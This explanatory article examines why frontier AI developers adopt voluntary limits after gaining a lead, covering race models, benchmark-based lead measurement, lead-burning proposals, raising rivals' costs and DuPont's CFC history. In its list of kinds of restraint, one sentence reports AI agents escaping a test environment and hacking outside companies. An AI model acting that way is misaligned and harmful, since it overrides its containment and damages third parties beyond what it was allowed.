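# AI companies that limit themselves only after gaining a lead

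## What does it mean to adopt restraint after gaining an advantage?

Companies developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes accept limits that no law imposes. A developer may promise to avoid using certain data, keep its research private, slow the training of its next model, or withhold a finished model from the public. Such limits have often come from companies that were ahead of their competitors. The timing is a reason for suspicion, because a leading company may gain from rules that make it harder to catch. There are also innocent explanations, since a leading company can be cautious with less risk of falling behind and is the first to see what the newest models can do.

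An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers set these by training the model, which means running it on huge amounts of text, images or other data, using thousands of specialised chips, and adjusting the parameters until the output improves. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The companies that compete most closely to build the most capable models are OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini).

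### Restraint, lead and late restraint

Restraint is a limit that a company places on its own data use, openness, training or release without a legal duty to do so. Motive plays no part in the definition. A company that cannot get enough chips for a larger model is not exercising restraint, and neither is one that obeys a court order. AI developers limit four things:

- Data: a company stops training its models on its customers' conversations.
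- Openness: a company that used to publish its models' trained parameters, so that anyone could run and modify them (open weights), keeps the next set to itself.
- Training, and the computing power that goes into it: OpenAI paused model training in 2026 after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.
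- Release: Anthropic let partner organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before it opened the model to the public, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of a research organisation that tracks AI progress, recounts.

A lead is how far one developer's best model is ahead of its rivals' best, usually measured in months. Late restraint is restraint that a company adopts after gaining a lead, or after using the thing it now limits.

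A company can limit itself after pulling ahead of its rivals or after benefiting from the practice it limits, and often only one of these is true. Suppose a company trains a model on millions of web pages without asking anyone, then announces that it will respect any site owner who objects. It keeps the trained model and gives up only later pages from those owners, while a newcomer that follows the same rule never gets the earlier pages either. The company could do this even if it ranked fifth. A company that is well ahead, by contrast, may give up something it has barely used, such as public sales of a new model. Being ahead affects whether a company can withstand a limit, and having already taken the benefit affects whether it loses anything by adopting one.

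Restraint often forms part of industry self-regulation, in which companies write and enforce the standards for their own conduct. American film studios, for example, rate films through their own trade body. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats self-regulation as one of four settings for governing AI. Enforcement depends on reputation and contracts, so a company that breaks a promise risks embarrassment or a lawsuit from a partner, but no fine from a regulator.

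Voluntary limits are looser in AI than in most industries because many are pledges by a single company, which can rewrite them alone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examines the voluntary commitments that developers made at the White House in July 2023 and at the Seoul AI summit. The developers designed the commitments, defined the risks and chose the criteria for success. They also report on their own compliance, and the paper found no external check on those reports.

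A company that asks governments to slow everyone down has not yet limited itself. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 for an international framework for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The petition does not restrict their employers until governments act.

### Three explanations of the timing

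According to the entrenchment explanation, a leader adopts limits because they protect its position. Keeping research private denies know-how to competitors. A voluntary standard that the leader already meets can become a condition of entry for everyone else. A leader can also support a law that burdens competitors more than itself, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Since developers write their own standards, a leader can easily choose ones that cost it little.

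On the slack explanation, leaders adopt limits because only a company with a lead can do so without falling behind. A developer with a six-month lead can spend two months on safety tests and still launch first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes such a pattern in a formal model of two firms, where the follower races and the leader pauses until either safety work or its rival catches up. The signatories of the pacing petition, who work in the industry, similarly wrote that no laboratory could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure".

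Under the late-risk explanation, companies adopt limits late because the dangers appear only in the most capable models, which leaders build first. Nobody could have withheld a model for its hacking skill in 2018, because models then had almost none. The events of 2026 fit this order. Anthropic disclosed in April that Mythos, still unreleased, could find and exploit security flaws that programmers had missed for almost twenty years, and OpenAI paused training after its own agents broke out. But both companies were also at or near the front, so the order of events does not rule out slack as an explanation.

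The explanations differ in what they predict about cost, about durability, and about rivals whose models are similarly capable.

| Explanation | Cost to the company | How long the limit lasts | What rivals with similar models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Small, or smaller than the cost to rivals | As long as it protects the company's position; when the lead shrinks, the company tries to extend the limit to others | Refuse the limit or campaign against it, if their market position is weaker |
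| Slack | Real, but no more than the lead can absorb | Until a rival draws level | Carry on, since they have no time to spare |
| Late risk | In proportion to the danger, even if the company loses its lead | Until safeguards improve or the danger proves smaller | Adopt similar limits when their own models reach the same capability, whatever their rank |

Rivals' behavior is the best evidence of whether a leader limits itself because it has slack or because the risk emerged late. Suppose a developer in third place builds a model that can hack as well as the leader's could half a year earlier. If it also withholds the model, slack can't be the reason, because it has no lead. This test is slightly less reliable because a follower may copy the leader's policy to reassure customers.

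Whether a limit outlasts a lead is weaker evidence of the company's motives than it seems. Once a rival has released an equally dangerous model, holding one's own model back protects few people, so a company that cares only about harm may drop its limit just as it loses the slack its lead provided. A limit that requires a large sacrifice can act as a costly signal, an action that reveals intentions because an insincere company would be unwilling to copy it. Smaller sacrifices prove little, since even a frightened company prefers precautions that require less of it. The same decision can also have more than one motive. Researchers may press for a limit out of fear, and managers may agree because the lead gives the company room to accept it.

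### Motive and effect

A company's reasons for making a pledge are separate from the pledge's effects. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. Slowing other developers reduces the danger of a very fast race, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. An outsider cannot tell from the redaction alone which consideration was decisive, and rivals learn equally little in either case.

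Restraint can also have effects that don't match its motive. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The US Defense Department responded by cutting its use of Claude and labelling the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department with models for classified networks, and within days Anthropic's app had climbed to the top of Apple's download charts. Restraint can still be beneficial when it is self-interested, as when a company withholds a dangerous model purely to please its investors.

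### Why a lead is hard to date

To say that a company limited itself only after gaining a lead, an observer has to know when the company was ahead. The usual evidence is benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that testers use to compare models. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a smaller index that combines nine.

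Leads on these scales are usually brief. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days from March 2023, but the next 17 models to lead, up to June 2026, held first place for a median of about seven weeks, Epoch AI found. Epoch counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so some of those leads lasted longer than the figures show. Even so, a company could lose its lead between starting to draft a pledge and publishing it.

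Public rankings also leave out models that companies keep internal. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, caution that the measured gaps are too small because laboratories do not always release their best models. Some models are ranked before the public can use them. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on October 28, 2026, while only selected users had access, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Progress made in private then appears all at once. Google had released no new proprietary model above its smaller Flash class for more than seven months before Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 23 points higher than its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

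Secrecy matters to the companies as well as to observers, because a leader that plans to pause until its rival catches up has to know how advanced the rival is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), summarizing Fudenberg and Koh's work, notes that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

Which company leads also depends on the task. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October, six different models led at least one of the nine tests, and the overall leader, Claude Opus 5.5, led three. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* showed that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's general scale but lost to it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. User votes give another order. In the week of November 9, users who compared anonymous answers on the Arena website put two Gemini models first,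 according to IT之家's Chinese weekly ranking, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), while Claude Fable 5.2 was setting a record on Epoch's index. The late-risk explanation depends on which company leads in the dangerous skill, and that company may trail overall.

The measured size of a lead depends on the method used. The October revision by Artificial Analysis widened the gap between the best model in its open-weights category and the overall leader from 3 points to 12. *How far behind are open models?* puts the same kind of gap at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily train for. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

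Companies judge for themselves whether they are ahead. Anthropic's revised safety policy contains a lead condition, a clause that ties restraint to being ahead or to rivals showing the same restraint. Its promise to delay dangerous work lapses if "we no longer believe we have a significant lead", and outsiders cannot inspect what the company believes. Developers also choose which comparisons to publish. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot released 35 benchmark results for its Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. A company can usually find a result that makes it look far ahead to investors, or hard pressed by rivals when it drops a limit.

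### How far apart the developers are in late 2026

The three leading developers' models score within four points of each other on the Artificial Analysis index. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores 61, as Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported on November 18.

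Epoch AI's index shows how quickly such a lead can disappear. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 with a score of 174, five points above the previous record. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models have gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, so five points correspond to about four months of progress. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out about a week later, and by November 26 the commentator Parekh (2026), writing in *AI*, put both companies at 174. A lead expressed in months reflects how fast the frontier has moved, not how soon a rival will catch up, because the rival may have its next model nearly ready.

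Other competitors are further back. Edwards and Emberson found that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range from four to fourteen. How much time a leader can spare therefore depends on which companies it counts as rivals, since Anthropic is months ahead of open-weight models but barely ahead of OpenAI.

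## Why might a company in front slow down when a company behind would not?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a developer's caution depends on its place in a race, with several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

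A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. The leader then chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, because any higher level would give the second team a reason to overtake it. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is better for the second team only if s − Δ is larger than s(1 − e), which means that s must be larger than Δ/e.

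With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. If enmity rises to 1, the safety level falls to 0.2. A team with no lead has no slack, so it takes no precautions. Extra competitors increase the risk of disaster because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the paper's formulas give a disaster probability of 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

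Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk can rise when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, because both take full precautions. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. A leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions.

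### A race in which the leader pauses

Each team in that model chooses its safety level once. Real companies can speed up, slow down and respond to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, allows for this. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability grows at its chosen speed, so one unit of time at full speed adds one unit of capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, so a racing firm's capability always grows faster than the threshold.

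The danger depends only on how far the more capable model is above the threshold. There is no danger at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the rate (the hazard) stays the same or rises as the distance grows. Pausing does not end the danger immediately, because the existing model remains above the threshold until safety catches up.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate exp(αA − βB) until a disaster happens, where α > β > 0. A firm's own progress therefore raises its profits, its rival's progress lowers them by less, and both firms gain if they advance equally. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. The firms care about disasters only for that reason, not because of harm to anyone else.

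The paper looks for equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own. In the racing equilibrium both firms go at full speed whatever happens. The pacing equilibrium has different rules for different positions:

- A firm that is behind races until it draws level.
- A firm that is ahead picks the most profitable moment to stop, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up.
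- Firms that are level race while they are below the threshold and move at speed g once they are on it. If they are moderately far above it, they pause. If they are very far above it they race, because the wait would cost too much.

The follower races because its progress raises its profits without adding to the danger. The danger depends on the best model, which the leader has, so only the leader can reduce it by stopping. Stopping halts the leader's profit growth and lets the follower's progress cut into its profits, but it also makes the leader more likely to survive to collect later profits.

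In the 2013 model, a lead gives a team room for precautions. Here, the leader instead slows down because its own AI model creates the risk, which is closer to the late-risk explanation. The lead still matters because the leader gives it up by waiting.

Whether pacing is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold as profitable as it is under the actual risk, which may rise. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not when the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5. When it is above (1 − g)α = 1, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing no longer is. Between these values both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing.

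Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the middle range, with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader is exactly on the safety threshold and 0.1 units ahead of its rival. With this hazard and lead, whether the leader is better off slowing down now depends on what the rival will do once it has caught up. If the rival will also slow down, the leader is better off slowing down. If the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up and then racing, and 0.3448 by racing from the start (in units of its initial profit rate).

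A leader can also be too far above the threshold to stop. When safety is far behind, the firm would lose so much growth and face so much risk while waiting for it to catch up that racing on is more profitable. A leader that never slows down may therefore believe that the danger is small, or that safety work is too far behind to be worth waiting for.

### A worked example of a pause

Suppose safety rises at g = 0.5, the leader is 1 unit above the threshold and 1.5 units ahead of the rival, and the hazard is high enough for the leader to pause immediately. During the pause, safety gains on the leader at 0.5 units of capability per unit of time, so it would need 2 units of time to catch up. But the rival, moving at full speed, catches up with the leader after 1.5 units of time.

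By the time the rival catches up, the threshold has risen by 0.75, so both firms are 0.25 above it. If the leader had kept racing, it would have been 1.75 above the threshold at that time. The two firms now pause together for another 0.5 units of time, until the threshold reaches them, and then advance side by side at speed 0.5.

If the rival had started 2.5 units behind, safety would have arrived after 2 units of time, before the rival caught up. The leader would then have moved on at speed 0.5 while the rival kept racing, and the rival would have closed the remaining 0.5 units in one more unit of time.

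Either way, the leader gives up its whole lead. With β = 1, a rival's advance of 1.5 units cuts the leader's profit rate by a factor of about 4.5. A firm that cares only about money would accept this only if it otherwise faced a serious risk of losing everything.

### Why the timing does not reveal the motive

The pursuit of profit alone can lead a company in front to pause while its rivals race. Seeing this happen is therefore not enough to conclude that the leader is unusually conscientious or that it is trying to shut competitors out. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the losses to society. A conscientious leader would therefore pause in more situations than a purely commercial one, but in many situations the two would do the same thing.

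The model also complicates the test of whether rivals adopt similar limits when their AI systems reach the same capability. In the pacing equilibrium they do, because the follower stops racing once it has caught up with the leader and is above the threshold. This behaviour is still evidence against slack as the explanation, but it isn't evidence of conscience, because profit alone could explain it.

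A pause would reveal more about the leader's motives if it expected its rival to keep racing and the danger was only moderate. In the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, such a pause loses money, so a purely commercial firm would avoid it. But when the effective hazard is above 1, even a brief slowdown is profitable against a rival that never stops. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would have to know how dangerous the company believes its model is, and companies have reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down.

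### Why hidden models make pacing harder

Pacing works only if each firm can see whether the other is keeping to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which the company holds a new model internally for a fixed time before releasing it. Until the release, the rival cannot see the model, and the model earns no profit and creates no danger.

A firm that secretly speeds up can race for the whole of this lag while its rival keeps to speed g. With g = 0.5 and a lag of six months, it gains the equivalent of three months' progress at full speed before the rival notices. The rival can then race as well, but the gap stays the same when both move at the same speed, so the cheat keeps its advantage. A longer lag makes cheating more attractive.

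Pacing can survive more secrecy when the danger is greater. With the earlier values of α, β and g, a discount rate of 3, and a hazard that is constant above the threshold, the paper's formula implies that pacing survives a lag of up to about 0.09 units of time when the hazard is 0.6, and up to about 0.61 when it is 0.9. Pacing can survive any lag if the hazard is above 1, but fails even with a very short lag if the hazard is below 0.5. Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow it.

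This is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found about information. In their model, a team can respond to what it learns only by choosing how much risk to run, and a leader that learns a rival is close takes more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can race to punish a cheater, and they can do so sooner if they detect the cheating sooner. Which result applies to AI companies depends on whether they can still adjust to one another after they learn who is ahead. They can for now, since they release new models every few weeks, but a company that expected a single decisive breakthrough would be closer to Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model.

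A lead also gives some protection against being deceived. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models restraint between a leading country and a following one. In the model, a deceived leader has time to respond because the follower must first close the gap. The leader has less time if the follower relies little on know-how spreading from the leader, since such a follower catches up faster.

### What people did in an experimental race

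These models assume firms that calculate perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more play money in that round. Against a Safe opponent, it earned 2.4 units instead of 1, and against an Unsafe opponent, it earned 2 instead of 0.6.

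The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize. Unsafe choices added to a player's risk of a setback that would wipe out their earnings. This risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who always chose Unsafe, and half that for a player who did so half the time. Only players who won or tied ran this risk.

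Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60% and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The 90% and 60% groups chose Unsafe about equally often.

The clearest other pattern in the 2,888 decisions by 338 participants was that people tended to copy their opponents. In the fullest version of the analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

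The evidence on leads is weaker. In that same version, each extra step ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. The result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out each player's first-round choice (−0.238, p = 0.113). In a simpler version that estimated a single effect for all situations, the coefficient was slightly positive, so there was no sign that a lead made players less likely to choose Unsafe.

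For players who had just chosen Unsafe, a second coefficient of +0.466 offsets the first. When their opponent had played Safe, the two coefficients add up to +0.17, so a larger lead was associated with slightly more risk-taking, if anything. Only players who had already stopped taking risks became more careful as their lead grew.

In the game, both players start level and Unsafe is the faster move, so a player can only get ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent. Every leader in the experiment had thus gained its lead by taking more risks. Some then slowed down, which is late restraint in both senses, while others kept choosing Unsafe. This implies that if an AI company gained its lead through risky choices and is still making them, the lead is a poor reason to expect caution.

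Players who were losing may have chosen Unsafe because they had little to lose, not because they feared falling behind, and the experiment cannot distinguish these motives. A player who finishes second cannot suffer a setback, so someone well behind risks little by choosing Unsafe, while someone in front risks the prize and all other earnings. Fudenberg and Koh's follower is in a similar position, because its progress adds no danger. The experiment also left out harm to other people, which is the main concern about advanced AI.

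Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated which simple strategies would spread through a population if people imitated successful players. Under strong imitation, the winning strategy at a maximum risk of 10% was to choose Unsafe every time. At 60% it was to open with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to open with Safe and then copy the opponent. The winning strategy at 60% resembles the behavior of a company that gambles early and later offers to limit itself if its rivals do the same.

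### How strong the pull of the prize would have to be

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits rise smoothly with capability, and no level of capability ends the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, adds a commercial prize that one company wins. In Gan's paper, three companies pass through a takeoff period, which begins with an AI model that can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI models more capable.

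Gan takes his starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If all three companies put half their computing power into capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a common rule set the best speed for the three companies together, the takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

The model's central quantity is a hurdle: how much safer one more month of delay must make the takeoff before a company accepts it. Gan measures this as a reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period. For a racing company the hurdle is 8.3 percentage points for each month of delay, made up of:

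- 0.25 points for impatience, because later profits are worth less than earlier ones
- 0.5 points because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds
- 7.5 points because arriving later reduces its chance of winning the prize.

Under a common rule, only the first item remains, because delay no longer affects who wins. The rule also takes all of the danger into account. The hurdle when companies race is therefore 33 times as high as it is under a common rule.

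Gan inferred the figure of 7.5 from an assumed speed of racing, rather than measuring how badly companies want to win. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, then calculated how strong the contest would have to be to make this their best decision. The figure also depends on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the whole hurdle falls to 1.7 points, and the contest makes up a little over half of it.

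The three figures also make the split between the causes look clearer than it is. Removing only the contest would cut the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. But if each company already counted all of the danger from its own research, the contest would account for only 39% of the improvement. Each cause makes the other worse, because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates gives more weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

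The companies in Gan's model start level and keep the same research share throughout, so none has a lead to give up. The model is more useful for estimating what one company achieves if it alone holds back.

| Share of computing power the company spends on capability research | What its two rivals then spend | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three companies follow the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
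| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

With no restraint, all three companies spend 50% and the risk is 75%. A company that nearly stops its capability research therefore achieves 27% of the benefit the same limit would have if it bound everyone. That is substantial for one company's decision, and its rivals slow down somewhat instead of racing harder. But the company also gives up most of its chance at the prize, so Gan concludes that such a pledge would not hold.

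Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary agreement that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. In the model, the accord leaves the hurdle at 8.3 because each company gains as much from speeding up as before. If the audits led every company to raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. A common rule on speed with the same safety effort would lower it to about 4%. With audits alone, the companies would offset part of the safety gain by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. That response is extreme, and partly reflects the model's assumption that companies earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff.

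Gan also considers what would happen if every company published its research findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and the companies would slow to the pace set by the common rule without being told to. He adds that publication would fall short of this in practice, because companies publish late, keep some of their work private and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading the rest.

### Spending a lead on safety

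Some people who expect the race to continue want the leader to use its lead for safety work. *Against SURA*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), describes a plan in which companies that take safety seriously first get ahead, then pause for as long as they can without being overtaken. They use the pause for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. Supporters call this "burning the lead". A company six months ahead can pause for up to six months, and two companies that are jointly two months ahead of the next competitor can pause for up to two.

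Alexander prefers a global pause and defends this plan as a fallback. Under the plan, the pause comes at the last possible moment so that researchers can study systems on the brink of superintelligence and get help from them. Pausing earlier would use up the lead on weaker systems, from which researchers would learn less. If the argument is right, a company with sincere motives would slow down late and only while in the lead. A company protecting its position might do the same.

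In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous critic CA23 thinks Anthropic is following a version of this plan, racing to build the most capable AI it believes it can control and then pausing to use its lead to work on alignment. CA23 objects that this lead may be less than a month. Public rankings support the objection, since Anthropic's November lead on Epoch AI's index lasted less than three weeks.

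In Alexander's version, though, the lead that matters is the one over the nearest company that would refuse to join the pause. If the three leading American developers all paused, that would be their lead of about seven months over Chinese developers. But each would have to trust the others to stop when they had the most to lose by stopping, and while their best models were still hidden inside their companies.

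The plan to pause until a rival catches up and then race again is also very close to a strategy that lowers the leader's profits in Fudenberg and Koh's example. Against a rival that never slowed, that strategy earned the leader an expected profit of 0.3396 instead of 0.3448, a small loss of about 1.5%. A company interested only in profit would use up its lead against such a rival if it thought the danger very high, and would otherwise keep going.

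A leading company can more easily pause as an experiment if it would lose little by doing so. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading company stop its capability research, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume if the others do not follow. Irving argues that promising in advance to pause if others do would not be easier for companies. Such a promise would require them to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which he thinks companies rarely do, whereas a company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects.

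None of these plans creates more time than the lead allows. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, argues that this is far too little. Lifland estimates that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would want American developers to resume as slowly as they could without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down.

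## When does a limit cost rivals more than the company that supports it?

A company that limits only itself gives its rivals time to catch up. If the same limit becomes a rule for everyone, the company may gain from it, because a cost that is the same for every developer takes up a larger share of a small developer's budget. The entrenchment explanation is strongest where a leader backs such a rule.

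### Raising rivals' costs

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), using a market with one dominant firm and many small competitors that have to accept the going price. When the small firms' costs rise, they sell less at any given price, which leaves more customers for the dominant firm and lets it charge more. The dominant firm can therefore profit even from a measure that raises its own costs. It is sure to profit if the price at which it can sell its current output rises by more than its average cost per unit.

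Salop and Scheffman contrast raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive competitors out and hopes to recover the money later. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, and even if every competitor survives.

Suppose a new law requires every AI developer to have its models tested, at a cost of $20 million a year. A leader with annual revenue of $10 billion pays 0.2% of it. An entrant with revenue of $50 million pays 40%, and may have to close. If it closes and half of its sales go to the leader, the leader gains $25 million in revenue. At a profit margin of 80%, that adds $20 million in profit, which covers the leader's testing. If the same happens with a second entrant of that size, the leader makes $20 million a year from the rule. The leader would also break even without any closures if the rule let it raise its prices by 0.2% without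 losing customers.

The result changes if there are several leaders. Three equal leaders would each pay $20 million but would share the customers of any company that closed, so each would need three closures to break even. But the example counts only the entrant's present sales. If the leader thinks an entrant has a 5% chance of one day taking $1 billion a year of its business, removing that threat is worth an average of $40 million a year to the leader at the same margin, which is twice the cost of the testing.

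### Heading off a stricter law

A company may also limit itself to prevent a law from being passed. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, citizens who want a law must pay to organise and lobby for it. If an industry voluntarily improves its conduct enough, the law would no longer benefit citizens enough to justify that cost.

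Suppose a strict law would be worth $100 million to the public and a successful campaign for it would cost $30 million. If companies voluntarily provide $75 million of the benefit, a campaign could add only $25 million, so nobody starts one. The companies avoid the most demanding part of the law, and the public is slightly better off, with $75 million instead of the $70 million that would remain after paying for the campaign. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out conditions under which both sides gain. They also used growth in conservation group membership as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that American companies cut toxic chemical releases more where membership had grown.

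The public gains only if it can tell how much the companies are providing. If people believe a voluntary programme is worth $75 million when it is worth $20 million, they drop a campaign that would have been worthwhile. This mistake is easy to make because AI developers mostly report on their own compliance with their voluntary commitments.

Raising rivals' costs requires a law, which a company trying to avoid regulation would rather not have. A company can still pursue both aims by supporting a mild law in place of a harsh one.

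### DuPont and the ban on CFCs

The chemical company DuPont did this in the 1980s, when it supported international limits on one of its best-known products, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These gases were used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reconstructs the company's decisions with help from its officials. (This is James Maxwell, not John Maxwell.) In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

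In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1975 DuPont officials pledged to stop making CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". The wording left open who would decide whether the research was credible.

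DuPont then spent a decade resisting regulation. It asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better science, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Consumers acted before regulators did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other brands followed, and federal agencies proposed phasing out most aerosol uses.

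European governments rejected the American restrictions on CFCs in aerosols, so European producers kept selling CFCs for that use. DuPont and other US manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the global market because of the restrictions. The American industry was also left with too many factories, which kept prices flat in real terms for more than a decade and kept profit margins low.

When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits on CFCs in 1980, DuPont helped found a trade association to oppose them. New scientific reports soon lowered the predicted ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Its scientists had found several substitutes, but they were either too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs while CFCs remained legal.

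In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following June, two DuPont scientists began a review and concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. The company's environmental manager also believed that strict American rules were coming unless industry acted. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits.

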